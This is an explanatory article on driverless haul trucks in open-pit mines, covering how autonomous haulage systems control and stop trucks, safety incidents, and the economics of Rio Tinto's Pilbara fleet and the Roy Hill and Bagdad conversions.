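# Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines: operating record, safety and economics

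## How a driverless haul fleet works

An autonomous haulage system moves rock around a surface mine in trucks with no driver in the cab. It consists of the trucks, the central software that sends them orders, satellite positioning, a radio network and a control room where a few people supervise the fleet. The trucks run in an autonomous zone, the part of the mine that only authorised people and suitably equipped vehicles may enter. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of mining machinery, brought its system to market in 2008. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) dates the first commercial fleets, in Chile and Australia, to the same year. Komatsu's American rival Caterpillar followed in 2013 with fleets at two Western Australian iron ore mines, Solomon and Jimblebar, according to the company's 2022 press release, *Milestone*.

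### The pit, its roads and its trucks

An open pit is a wide hole that miners deepen in steps. They drill holes into the rock and set off explosives in them to make digging easier, according to *Blast Hole Seeking and Dipping* (2025), a paper on a robot that inspects such holes. An excavator then scoops the broken rock into trucks, which carry ore to a crusher and waste to a dump. The roads shift as the digging moves and the dumps grow.

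The trucks are far too big for public roads. MIT Technology Review's *Mining 24 Hours a Day with Robots* (2016) compared each one to a small two-storey house. Caterpillar's driverless models are in the 190- to 370-tonne classes. Komatsu's most common driverless model, the 930E, carries 290 tonnes, according to the Mining.com news item *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*.

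*Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a code of practice from the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, sets the width of a two-lane haul road at 3.5 times the width of the largest truck, so a truck nine metres wide needs a 31.5-metre road. Long climbs work best at gradients of 7% to 9%, and 10% is the accepted limit. Where the ground drops away at the roadside, mines build a windrow, a bank of earth at least half as high as the largest truck's tyre, so a tyre four metres across needs a bank at least two metres high. A windrow should turn a straying truck back onto the road, but the department warns mines not to rely on it to stop a runaway truck.

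### One haul cycle

A haul cycle is one round trip in which a truck queues, loads, hauls, dumps and returns. Each leg begins with an order from dispatching software. *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025) describes the usual sequence. At the start of a shift, a truck requests a loading site. Once full, it requests a place to dump, either a crusher or a waste dump with several unloading positions. Once empty, it requests a loading site again. The sequence also applies to trucks with drivers, but in a driverless fleet the order goes to a computer on the truck.

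The order gives only a destination, and the route comes from a digital map of the zone. The map shows lanes, intersections, loading areas and dump positions, and staff update it from surveys as the pit changes. The central software reserves a stretch of mapped lane ahead of the truck, called the permission line, and gives no other driverless truck the same stretch. As the truck advances, the software extends the line in front and frees the road behind. The principle predates the commercial fleets. *Permission system for controlling interaction between autonomous vehicles in mining operation* (Burns and Parfenov, 2004) is a patent for a scheme that divides a mine into "permission zones", inside which an autonomous vehicle can move freely within preset limits.

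A driverless truck finds its position with high-precision GPS and scans for obstacles with radar and laser sensors, as MIT Technology Review described at Rio Tinto's West Angelas mine in Western Australia. The onboard computer compares this position with the mapped lane, steers the truck to stay inside it, and brakes if the truck's body crosses the edge.

People still operate the excavators that load driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that excavator automation was limited to aids for the operator, and they did not expect automated excavators soon. The truck must therefore stop within reach of the operator's bucket. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one such approach, in which a controller, who supervises the trucks from the control room, directed a truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring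 it under the bucket. Once the excavator operator has filled the tray, the truck leaves with its next order and climbs out of the pit. At the dump it reverses into position, tips its load and goes back for more.

### Truck, central software and controller

Under ISO 17757, the international standard for these machines, a machine in autonomous mode performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without an operator, although a person may still supply the destination. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline from the NSW Resources Regulator, the mine safety authority of New South Wales, reproduces this definition. The truck's onboard computer therefore controls steering, speed and braking from second to second, and it responds to an obstacle by slowing, stopping or sounding the horn. Central software coordinates the vehicles by matching trucks to excavators and dumps and allocating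 road space among them.

The controller handles tasks that the automated system does not. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers answering requests for access, slowing trucks when the roads are slippery, and remotely tipping a truck's load after its dump assignment has failed. A colleague called the builder plans the trucks' work in the system. One controller reported looking after about 25 trucks with one builder's help.

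The control room need not be at the mine. Rio Tinto assigned supervision of its trucks to staff in Perth, about 1,200 kilometres south of the West Angelas mine. Controllers cannot see the surface of a ramp, whether they work in Perth or in an office beside the pit. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that someone in the mine has to report a wet road before the controller can slow the trucks on it.

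### The machines that keep their crews

People still work in the zone where the driverless trucks run. Besides the excavators, graders smooth the roads, water carts spray them to keep the dust down, and dozers push up rock at the dumps and around the digging face. Supervisors, surveyors and mechanics come in light vehicles, mostly four-wheel drives. The NSW Resources Regulator gives inspections, repairs, road maintenance and operator changeovers as reasons for people to be there. Manufacturers have started to automate some of this work. Caterpillar supplied Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine with a driverless water truck, which it says was the world's first, and Komatsu has added water trucks to its system.

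A mine may also run crewed haul trucks. Most early adopters kept the two kinds apart, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick found newer sites that mix them. One mine had 82 trucks to convert and a haulage circuit too complicated to split in half, so it ran both kinds together, and the system treated the crewed trucks as if they were driverless.

Each crewed machine has a site awareness display, a screen in the cab that shows nearby driverless trucks and their permission lines. A line that bends right at the next intersection means the truck will turn right. The display helps only if the driver looks at it at the right moment and reads it correctly. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a light-vehicle driver who was still zooming out to find a truck's permission line when the truck's headlights swung towards him. Another driver lost track of the road while studying a display between the front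 seats, and came to rest about four metres from a driverless truck.

### What stops a truck

A driverless truck can travel only to the end of its permission line, where it must wait. This keeps driverless trucks apart, but permission lines don't control crewed vehicles such as graders and light vehicles. The system therefore uses the position that each crewed vehicle broadcasts to calculate a virtual boundary around it, called a safety bubble. If the bubble crosses a driverless truck's lane, the truck brakes.

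The safety bubble around a vehicle depends on that vehicle broadcasting its position. In October 2018, a worker at a Western Australian open pit went to recover a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp. He started it and drove off manually before its awareness system was fully working, and a second driverless truck passing in the only free lane ran into it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that every component had worked as intended. The driver had no sign that his truck was not yet transmitting, and he could not see the other truck coming up behind.

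Onboard sensors have to detect anything without a transmitter, such as a fallen rock or a person on foot. Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022) describes the company's lidar, which locates solid objects by bouncing laser light off them. Its 64 lasers fire more than a million times a second while the unit spins at 600 revolutions a minute, and the reflections form a cloud of points around the truck. Dust also reflects light, and when Caterpillar first bought the device, trucks stopped for dust nearly 200 times a day. A company specialist said in 2022 that, thanks to machine learning, they no longer even slowed down for it, though Caterpillar was describing its own product. Staff at the mines that Haight and Burgess-Limerick studied were less positive about driverless trucks in general, reporting that detection works poorly in reverse and that trucks have backed into obstacles.

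Loss of the radio link also stops a truck. This is a sensible default, but one failed transmitter can halt trucks that have nothing in their way. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), an earlier code of practice, therefore tells planners to consider delays, lost data and the time a truck takes to switch between wireless cells, as well as bandwidth. People can also stop the trucks with emergency stop buttons that send a halt command over the radio. The same code calls for emergency procedures to isolate all or part of the zone and shut the machines down.

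All these layers end in the same brakes on the same dirt road. The 2026 Western Australian code gives a formula for the stopping distance *S*, in metres:

*S* = *tV*/3.6 + *V*²/(254(*d* + 0.01*g*))

Here *V* is the speed in kilometres an hour, *t* the delay in seconds before the brakes take hold, *d* a friction factor (0.47 on a good dry road) and *g* the gradient in per cent, negative when the truck is going downhill. At 40 km/h with a two-second delay, a truck on the flat covers 22 metres before it starts to brake and 13 metres while braking, about 36 in all. Down a 10% ramp it needs 39 metres. If water on the same ramp cuts the friction factor to 0.2, the distance rises to 85 metres. The code is meant for human drivers, and a computer may well react faster, but that would shorten only the distance covered before braking starts. The braking distance itself depends on speed, slope and grip.

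Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and the truck braked, but the two still collided in seven of these cases.

### Four states, and how to tell them apart

Anyone approaching a stationary truck needs to know why it has stopped. In autonomous mode, the truck is carrying out assigned tasks and may have stopped only to wait its turn. In exception mode, it has stopped itself with all brakes on, for instance because a safety bubble lies across its path, and it may drive off as soon as the cause clears. In suspended mode, the system holds it until someone deliberately releases it. In manual mode, a person in the cab drives it, and it should accept no commands from the central software.

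Exception mode is dangerous because a truck in that state looks as if it has finished work, but its last order is still active. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes exception mode as unsafe to approach and contrasts it with suspended mode. Open Autonomy, an industry website, likewise distinguishes a machine that has stopped from one that is safe to approach, which it says must not restart without deliberate human action.

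Mode indicator lights on the truck show people on the ground which mode it is in. The horn gives a later and poorer warning. The trucks in WorkSafe Western Australia's report sounded two blasts before they moved forward, the same signal that the 2026 code recommends to drivers of crewed machines. The code recommends one blast before starting the engine, two before going forward and three before reversing, with a five-second pause each time, which gives a person halfway up a ladder little time to get clear. The lights are useful only to someone who has had the controller suspend the truck and then reads them before walking over.

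### Why a mine is easier than a public road

A mine is private land, so its operator has more control over drivers than a city does. The operator decides who enters, trains them, and can require every vehicle to carry a transmitter and a display. The trucks repeat a few routes all day, from excavator to dump and back, under speed limits and usually with a ban on overtaking. Almost everyone on the road works for the mine or one of its contractors. Herman Herman, then director of the National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that driverless vehicles were easier to introduce in mines because "these environments are already highly regulated".

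The operator can also stop everything. A car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, but a haul truck that stops in its lane keeps its reservation, and the software holds the other driverless trucks back. Because the consequence is lost production, the designers of these systems can have trucks stop in nearly every case of doubt.

The ground in a mine is harder for driving software to handle than a city street. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting software from public roads to large dump trucks on construction sites, which resemble mines in this respect. The difficulties included airborne dust, ground without the regular structure of a street, and sites that changed constantly. A ramp in a pit may move within a month. Much of what makes a mine easier than a public road therefore depends on the operator continually redrawing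 the map, maintaining the roads and controlling the gates. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025), a fact sheet on collisions involving autonomous machines, lists road layout and the separation of people from vehicles as critical controls, alongside collision detection and the autonomous system itself.

### Counting the hours

A year has 8,760 calendar hours. Availability is the share of those hours in which a truck is mechanically fit to work and not in the workshop. Utilisation is the share of available hours in which it works. Multiplying calendar hours by availability and utilisation gives the truck's operating hours. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

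| | Crewed truck | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar hours | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Availability | 85% | 85% |
| Available hours | 7,446 | 7,446 |
| Utilisation | 80% | 90% |
| Operating hours | 5,957 | 6,701 |

The second truck works about 745 more hours than the first, or 12.5%, and spends no less time in the workshop. Companies define these terms differently. Some state utilisation as a share of calendar hours, which would turn the 80% in the table into 68%, so comparing two mines requires their definitions as well as their percentages.

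The extra hours come mainly from breaks and shift changes. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote one mine's account of the drills that bore its blast holes. The operator's lunch lasted an hour, but the trip to the canteen took perhaps 30 minutes each way, so the drill stood idle for two hours. Over two shifts a day, that would come to 1,460 hours a year. A driverless truck avoids such losses, but it still stops for fuel. It also waits when a road closes, when the radio network fails, when the excavator has no blasted rock to dig, or when the excavator operator takes a lunch break.

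Operating hours also don't measure how much rock a truck moves, since they usually include time spent in queues. If a 290-tonne truck completes a cycle every 30 minutes, the 745 additional hours would add about 432,000 tonnes a year. But driverless trucks may take longer on each trip because they stop for doubtful obstacles or wait at intersections. If the cycle lengthened from 30 minutes to just under 34, the whole gain would disappear.

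## Rio Tinto's Pilbara fleet: what the extra hours are worth

Rio Tinto, an Anglo-Australian mining company, has used driverless trucks since 2008 at its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region in the north of Western Australia. Few fleets have run longer. The company has published estimates of the hours and money the trucks save, which consultants quote when advising other mines.

### From five trucks to most of the fleet

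The trial began at the West Angelas mine with five Komatsu trucks, according to Brundrett's 2014 MBA project on the business case for the technology. The first 100 million tonnes took more than four years. By its 2014 annual meeting, Rio Tinto had 53 driverless trucks at four mines and had moved 150 million tonnes with them, iTnews reported in *Rio Tinto grows driverless truck fleet*. The company had planned to have 150 trucks working by 2015. It fell well short, and in 2018 it was aiming for about 140 by the end of 2019, according to Gardner Business Media's *Australian Mining Company Expands Autonomous Truck Fleet*.

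In January 2018, the total ore and waste moved by Rio Tinto's driverless trucks passed one billion tonnes. More than 80 of the company's almost 400 Pilbara haul trucks were then driverless, and they had moved about a quarter of the ore and waste in 2017. Nearly all of them were new trucks that were already driverless when they arrived at the mines. The company put its first converted Komatsu truck to work in September 2017, and three months later it approved converting 48 more Komatsu and Caterpillar trucks. It had 95 driverless trucks by June 2018, according to Sharecast's *Rio Tinto talks up Pilbara iron ore at Perth presentation*. It also ordered 20 driverless Caterpillar trucks for a new mine, Koodaideri (later renamed Gudai-Darri), according to Mining.com's *Rio Tinto chooses Caterpillar for autonomous fleet at Koodaideri mine*.

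By about 2024 Rio Tinto had more than 360 driverless trucks in the Pilbara, 84% of its fleet there, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, August 2026) puts the share above 90%. If the fleet has stayed at about 430 trucks, at least 385 of them now run without drivers. Rio Tinto (2025) also plans to use driverless trucks at new deposits near West Angelas, with the first ore due in 2027.

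### The reported gains

In September 2015 Rio Tinto (2015) told investors that its driverless trucks were 12% more productive than its crewed ones and had cut load-and-haul costs by 13%. Those costs cover digging up broken rock and trucking it away, but not drilling, crushing, the railway or the port. At about the same time, City A.M.'s *Rio Tinto rolls out driverless trucks to transport iron ore* cited unnamed industry insiders who estimated that each truck could save up to 500 hours of work a year.

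Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, with load-and-haul costs per tonne about 15% lower. The company's *Automation* web page gives the same two figures for 2018. Matthew Holcz, managing director of the Pilbara mines, later told the BBC that automation had raised productivity by an estimated 15%.

Rio Tinto did not publish the hours its crewed trucks worked alongside these claims, so converting the 700 extra hours to a percentage requires an outside figure. *Mine Planning and Selection of Autonomous Trucks* (Price, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual schedule for a crewed truck as 5,000 to 6,000 hours a year, which would make the gain 12% to 14%. At 5,800 hours it would be 12%, the same as the productivity gain claimed in 2015. The two claims may therefore describe one effect, with nearly all the extra output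 coming from longer working time rather than faster trips. However, Rio Tinto did not define "productive" in 2015, and the match could be a coincidence.

Price and colleagues expected more, about 7,000 hours from a driverless truck. They called this an increase of 16% to 20%, which is right when compared with a crewed truck at the top of their range, but the increase would be 40% over a crewed truck that worked 5,000 hours. Price and the three colleagues all worked for Mining Technicians Group Australia, a firm that fits driverless systems to trucks, according to AMC Consultants' *The impact of adapting Automated Haulage Systems*.

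### Where the extra hours come from

Brundrett broke down the time lost to breaks and shift changes at one mine with 12-hour shifts. In each shift, a truck spent about an hour driving to and from the parking area and another hour parked there during breaks. Handovers between drivers took up to another hour a day. The total was up to five hours a day, or 1,825 hours over a full year, which is more than two and a half times the gain Rio Tinto reported.

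Part of the gap arises because trucks spend some days in the workshop, where they lose no time to lunch breaks, and because driverless trucks have stoppages of their own. A well-run crewed mine also loses less than five hours a day. It can use hot-seating, in which a relief driver takes over the truck as soon as the first one climbs down. A mine that already does this has fewer hours to gain from driverless trucks. *Autonomous Haul System Savings* (2016), a conference paper, compares driverless fleets with ordinary improvements of this kind and with a move to larger trucks. According to the paper, the gains that the big iron ore companies reported went far beyond the saving on drivers' pay.

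A crewed truck may also stand idle for a whole shift if its driver is ill and nobody can cover. In *Aussie coal producers dabbling further in automation*, Roker reported in July 2018 that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie attributed productivity gains of 15% to 20% at driverless iron ore mines partly to lower absenteeism. Fatigue also slows haulage. Drivers take longer over the same trip late in a shift, according to Brundrett, and one who becomes too tired to drive safely has to stop.

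Some of the gain comes from regularity and does not appear in operating hours. A Rio Tinto manager told MIT Technology Review that seconds and minutes add up when every truck pulls up to the excavator in the same way. In Parreira's *An interactive simulation model to compare an autonomous haulage truck system*, the simulated driverless trucks drove more slowly than people did but spent 28.7% less time queueing. When trucks arrive in a bunch, most of them wait while the excavator fills the first, and the excavator then waits for the next bunch. Evenly spaced trucks avoid both delays.

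### Hours that driverless trucks lose

At Greater Nammuldi, a group of three Rio Tinto mines, the BBC's reporter saw two driverless trucks stop because the road was rough. A driver would probably have slowed down and carried on. According to Price and colleagues, a driverless truck turning at a junction may also detect a windrow (a bank of earth) as an obstacle and stop, so mines move the windrow back by 10 to 20 metres. Mines also widen the haul roads for driverless trucks. For a Caterpillar 793F, which is 8.3 metres wide, a conventional road is about 29 metres wide and a road for driverless trucks is 32 to 34 metres wide.

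Driverless trucks also lose time when radio links fail, often on trips a driver could have finished. Bad weather stops both crewed and driverless trucks. Rio Tinto (2026) reported record quarterly iron ore production in the Pilbara at the end of 2025, after extreme weather had interrupted work earlier in the year.

The gain usually takes about 12 months to build up, according to Price and colleagues. During that time, staff learn to program routes, loading points and dumps for their own site, and people used to crewed trucks learn to work around driverless ones.

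Fortescue, another Pilbara iron ore company, calculated that its driverless Caterpillar trucks would be 38% more productive, but the actual gain was 13% to 15%. Dyson reported these figures in *Cost crunching* when Nev Power was Fortescue's chief executive. A Fortescue statement that Price and colleagues date to 2018 gives a gain of more than 30%. The lower result is close to Rio Tinto's figures, and it is more persuasive than most because Fortescue was admitting to a shortfall.

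### A worked example: 50 trucks or 45

Suppose a mine has 50 crewed trucks that each work 5,800 hours a year, and a driverless truck would work 6,500. If every truck carries 290 tonnes and completes two loads an hour, each driverless truck would move 406,000 more tonnes a year than a crewed one. The crewed fleet works 290,000 hours a year and moves 168 million tonnes. Moving the same tonnage would take 45 driverless trucks.

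The example assumes two loads an hour, which seems reasonable given Rio Tinto's totals. Between September 2015 and January 2018, the total moved by its driverless trucks rose from 400 million tonnes to one billion. That averages about 21 million tonnes a month, close to the 20 million given in Business Insider's *Australian mining giant Rio Tinto is using these huge self-driving trucks*. If the fleet averaged 70 trucks, each moved about 3.6 million tonnes a year, compared with 3.8 million in the example.

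The table shows the yearly saving from replacing the 50 trucks, in millions of US dollars. Most of the sources date from 2013 to 2020. The two costs marked "invented" have no published basis.

| Item | Assumption | Saving or cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 210 people at $100,000 | +21.0 |
| Controllers and support staff | 36 people at $100,000 | −3.6 |
| Fuel | 6% of $64 million | +3.8 |
| Tyres | 7.6% of $11.5 million | +0.9 |
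| Maintenance | no change | 0 |
| Licences and network upkeep | $100,000 a truck (invented) | −4.5 |
| Extra road grading | two graders with crews (invented) | −2.0 |
| Net saving | | +15.6 |

Running one truck day and night takes several drivers. Brundrett assumed four people working 12-hour shifts, two weeks on and two weeks off, and added 5% for holidays and absence to reach 4.2. A Caterpillar manager quoted by Price and colleagues used 4.5, and said in 2018 that driverless trucks had just dropped below 0.8 people per truck. Controllers are a small part of that. At Rio Tinto one controller looks after about 25 trucks, and staffing that job day and night takes 4.2 people, or 0.17 per truck. The rest are presumably technicians and other support staff.

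The example's wage of $100,000 is conservative for the Pilbara, where Brundrett described wages of $130,000 to $150,000 as common in 2014. By Rio Tinto's own account, reported in the trade magazine International Mining, the company saved more than $13 million in labour in 2017 by parking about 40 crewed trucks. That is at least $325,000 a truck, compared with $420,000 in the example. The example leaves out flights and camp accommodation, which would raise the saving at a remote mine.

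At a dollar a litre, Brundrett's fuel figures imply that each 225-tonne truck burns about 1.27 million litres a year. A larger truck would burn more. Parreira found that driverless trucks use 6.1% less fuel per tonne because they skip the trips to the parking area and drive more evenly. Price and colleagues report that a former Rio Tinto executive claimed a 13% saving, which would more than double the $3.8 million in the table.

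Estimates of tyre savings vary more widely. In Parreira's simulation, automation reduced tyre wear by 7.6%. A set of six tyres cost nearly $200,000 in 2014, and Price and colleagues say crewed Pilbara mines budget for 5,000 hours of use per set. They think driverless trucks could get 7,500 hours, which would cut the fleet's tyre bill by a third and save $3.8 million a year. Their reasons include fewer collisions with rocks, less wheel slip and smoother roads, but smoother roads need more grading, which would offset part of the saving.

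The example assumes no change in maintenance costs because the claims about them conflict. Rio Tinto's chief executive said in 2014 that driverless trucks had lowered these costs, and AMC Consultants allow for fewer engine and drivetrain overhauls. But Price and colleagues warn that a truck wears out sooner if it works more hours a year. In the example, 45 trucks work almost exactly the same total hours as 50, so parts that wear by the hour would cost about the same.

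### The money a mine spends first

Published conversion costs differ by a factor of about three. Wood Mackenzie estimated about $500,000 a truck in 2018. BHP, which also mines iron ore in the Pilbara, expected to spend less than $800 million on automating about 500 trucks, or up to about $1.6 million each, according to International Mining's *BHP studying autonomous haulage at Eastern Ridge, Daunia*. That figure presumably covers more than the equipment on the trucks. Besides that equipment, according to Brundrett, a mine with seven driverless trucks would need $3.55 million for radio stations, servers, positioning and monitoring equipment, and $3.14 million for installation, project staff, training and transport.

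At BHP's rate, 45 trucks cost $72 million to convert. The yearly savings arrive later, so they have to be discounted to compare them with money spent now. With a discount rate of 10%, which Brundrett also used, the net present value of the project is

*NPV* = *A*(1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ)/0.1 − *C*

where *A* is the net saving each year, *n* the number of years and *C* the money spent at the start. Over ten years, savings of $15.6 million a year are worth $96 million today. Subtracting the $72 million leaves $24 million before tax. The next table changes one circumstance at a time, with all amounts in millions of US dollars.

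| Case | Net saving a year | Spent at the start | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 crewed trucks replaced, ten years | 15.6 | 72 | +24 |
| Mine closes after five years | 15.6 | 72 | −13 |
| Staff cost $150,000 each | 24.3 | 72 | +77 |
| Staff cost $30,000 each | 3.4 | 72 | −51 |
| Ten crewed trucks replaced by nine | 2.0 | 14.4 | −2 |
| All 50 trucks converted, no extra rock | 14.7 | 80 | +10 |
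| New mine buys five fewer trucks | 15.6 | 47 | +49 |

Wages affect the result most. Brundrett put drivers' pay in Peru at about $30,000 a year or less, and at that level the example loses most of its initial investment. This agrees with Brundrett's finding that the best candidates for driverless trucks were large mines with highly paid drivers. In that analysis, replacing 45 crewed trucks saved about $80 million in present value over seven years when drivers earned $100,000 a year.

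Small fleets do worse because they still need a complete control room. The ten-truck case assumes that a controller, a planner and a technician must be on duty at all times, which takes 12.6 people for nine trucks. It also assumes one extra grader. It probably understates the small mine's costs, because it uses BHP's cost per truck even though the cost of a whole radio network would be spread over only nine trucks.

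The example omits the extra rock a mine must dig out to widen its roads. If a ramp along the pit wall is four metres wider, the wall above it has to move back four metres. With 100 metres of wall above the ramp, that adds 400 cubic metres of rock for every metre of ramp. AMC Consultants suggest that precise steering might instead allow narrower roads. The larger widths from Price and colleagues deserve more weight because they describe roads at driverless mines.

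### What the hours can buy

Most of the saving in the example comes from removing drivers and would exist even if the trucks worked no longer than before. Removing them saves $17.4 million a year in pay, after subtracting the cost of the new staff. The extra hours let the mine do without five trucks. At an assumed $5 million each, five trucks cost $25 million, equivalent to about $4 million a year over ten years. A crewed truck of the 225-tonne size that Brundrett studied cost about $4 million in 2014, and Skillings, a mining magazine, gives a range of $5.5 million to $9 million for the largest driverless trucks in 2026.

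The extra hours are worth far more if the mine can sell more ore. With all 50 trucks running driverless, it could move another 20.3 million tonnes of rock. If a third of this is ore and each tonne of ore earns a profit of $20, the mine would gain about $135 million a year, several times everything else in the example combined. Twenty dollars is a cautious guess for the Pilbara. According to Argus Media, Rio Tinto received $105 a tonne for its 61% grade ore delivered to China in the first half of 2026, with unit costs of $25. Freight and royalties also come out of the difference.

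To earn that money, the mine needs excavators that can load the extra rock, a plant that can process the ore and a railway that can carry it. Price and colleagues warn that faster haulage may just move the bottleneck to the processing plant. At Rio Tinto the bottleneck was the railway. Chris Salisbury, then head of its iron ore business, told investors that clearing it was a priority and that "capacity is not the same as tonnes shipped" (Rio Tinto, 2018). The company also had a policy, which it called value over volume, of not shipping every tonne it could. In those years, more truck hours could lower its costs but could not by themselves increase sales.

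*Towards Smarter Haulage Operations in an Open-Pit Limestone Mine* (Vermeer, 2026) shows the same limit on a smaller scale. Using data from a mine at Flandersbach in Germany, Vermeer simulated adding a single driverless machine to a crewed fleet. A driverless truck achieved little, because it still depended on loaders and other equipment that stopped for breaks and shift changes. A driverless load-and-carry machine, which digs up rock and takes it to the crusher by itself, raised throughput by nearly 8% because it could keep working through those stops. Large iron ore mines differ in many ways, but their driverless trucks, too, can work through the lunch hour only if someone relieves the excavator operator.

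### Testing Rio Tinto's figures

Rio Tinto's comparison for 2017 mixed the effect of automation with the effect of truck size. Its first 76 driverless trucks were all 290-tonne Komatsu 930Es. Many of its crewed trucks were smaller 830Es and 730Es, according to International Mining, which Brundrett lists at 220 and 190 tonnes. A larger truck carries more rock per driver and per trip, so its cost per tonne should be lower even with a driver. Rio Tinto did not say whether its 15% figure allowed for this.

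The 2017 totals raise the same problem. Driverless trucks made up about 20% of the fleet and moved about 25% of the rock, so each moved roughly a third more than the average crewed truck. A 930E carries about a third more than an 830E, so size alone could account for the whole difference in tonnes, although the numbers are too rough to prove that it did. Size is less likely to explain the 700 extra hours, since there is no obvious reason why a bigger truck would work longer. A newer truck could be expected to work longer, though, because it should spend less time in the workshop.

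Changes to the crewed fleet were at least as important as automation. By October 2017 Rio Tinto had fitted lighter trays and better tyres to its 830Es, among other measures, and the 20 tonnes this added to each load let it park about 40 trucks. By comparison, 700 more hours from each of 80 driverless trucks equal 56,000 hours, the work of fewer than ten crewed trucks at 5,800 hours each. Automation therefore explains only part of the improvement in Rio Tinto's haulage during those years, and the cheaper changes to the crewed trucks appear to have contributed more.

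Salisbury said in 2017 that the company would convert trucks only where doing so created value, taking into account the age of each fleet and the work it did. The early results therefore probably came from mines that suited driverless trucks. With more than 90% of the fleet now driverless, the average gain may be smaller than it was for the first 80 trucks. It could also be larger, since staff have had years of practice and the BBC heard that driverless trucks go faster with fewer crewed machines around them.

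Rio Tinto's costs for the whole business cannot show how much driverless trucks save, because other changes would hide any saving. The company cut its operating costs to $13.40 a tonne by 2018, but it was also running longer trains, loading more onto each truck and reducing its workforce from about 14,000 to 11,500. Meanwhile, its pits were moving farther from the crushers, which raised haulage costs. By the first half of 2026 the unit cost had risen to $25, although most of the trucks were driverless by then. Compared with a year earlier, a stronger Australian dollar added $2.10 a tonne and more expensive diesel added $0.80.

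Rio Tinto has been less open about what it spent. In 2014 it told iTnews that its Mine of the Future programme was yielding three to four times the original investment, a figure repeated a year later in iTnews' *Rio Tinto IT investment unlocks cost, productivity gains*. The programme also included driverless trains, automated drills and data systems, so the ratio is weak evidence of the return on the trucks alone. The company later declined to tell the BBC the total cost of automating the Pilbara, which observers put at several billion dollars.

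### Estimates from outside the company

Economists predicted the main effects before Rio Tinto published its results. In *Assessing the impact of driverless haul trucks in Australian surface mining*, Bellamy and Pravica (2011) expected lower employment costs and more productive hours at a large, remote open pit. They thought the savings might make some uneconomic mines profitable again.

Wood Mackenzie was more cautious in 2018, estimating "no real change in net present value" for driverless iron ore mines. It accepted that they were 15% to 20% more productive, but thought the initial spending cancelled out the lower running costs. It expected that spending to fall as the technology spread. Its scenario for an average Australian coal mine also supports the worked example's emphasis on wages. Lower labour costs made up more than 60% of the saving, and a mine that neither cut staff nor raised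 output saved only about $1 a tonne.

*Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks* (Malykhanov and Vosloo, 2024) reached a much more favourable result. It reports 924 simulations of an imaginary North American mine that included queues at excavators and dumps. Replacing crewed 100-ton trucks with driverless ones raised the mine's net present value by 23%. Driverless 40-ton trucks raised it by 31%, while crewed trucks of that size lowered it by 9% because each small load still needed a driver. The work began with a request from Pronto, which sells driverless systems, and the published summary gives no wages or equipment prices to check the result against.

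Parreira's simulation has had the longest influence. It gave a 21.3% gain in output and an annual return of 48.7% after tax, with seven driverless trucks doing the work of nine crewed ones. The results for crewed trucks matched four days of records from an unnamed mine in February 2010, but the results for driverless trucks came only from the model. Brundrett nevertheless described the study as one of "actual autonomous haul truck data", and Price and colleagues repeated the description, citing Brundrett.

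The return also depends heavily on replacing nine trucks with seven, which requires each truck to do 29% more work. At the prices Brundrett took from Parreira, nine crewed trucks cost $36 million and seven driverless ones cost $35 million, so buying fewer trucks offsets their higher price. The network and other set-up costs add $6.7 million, making the driverless fleet $5.7 million more expensive than the crewed one. With Rio Tinto's 12% gain, the mine would need eight driverless trucks, at $40 million, to move the same rock, and the additional spending would rise to $10.7 million.

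## Roy Hill and Bagdad: converting mines already at work

Nearly all of Rio Tinto's early driverless trucks arrived at the mines new and already fitted for driverless operation. A mine that owns dozens of serviceable crewed trucks has to convert them while the fleet keeps hauling ore. Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara, converted 78 trucks from two makers. Bagdad, a copper mine in Arizona, converted 33 trucks from one maker. Roy Hill took almost six years from agreement to completion, and Bagdad took about two.

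Hancock Prospecting, the company of the Australian mining magnate Gina Rinehart, owns most of Roy Hill. MQ World (2020) reported that the mine hired Epiroc, a Swedish equipment maker, in February 2020 to automate its fleet. ASI Mining, a Utah firm, supplied the driving and traffic software, then called Mobius. Epiroc, which then owned 34% of ASI Mining, bought the rest in 2024 and renamed the software LinkOA. Bagdad's owner, the American copper company Freeport-McMoRan, chose Caterpillar's own system for its Caterpillar trucks.

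The two owners gave different reasons. Rinehart sped up the conversion because of an extreme shortage of workers, according to Australian Mining Review's *Rinehart ramps up automation due to tight labour market*. Caterpillar and Freeport-McMoRan's *Agreement includes 33 Cat® 793 trucks being converted to autonomous haulage* (2023) lists better safety and fleet use, and estimates that Bagdad's trucks would idle for 10,000 fewer hours a year, or about 300 hours a truck. An idling truck burns fuel without moving, so the estimated savings are largely in fuel and emissions, whereas Rio Tinto's 700 extra hours were hours of work. Freeport-McMoRan also saw the project as a step towards electric trucks, according to Construction Equipment's *Caterpillar Converts Arizona Mine to Autonomous*.

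### What a retrofit adds to a truck

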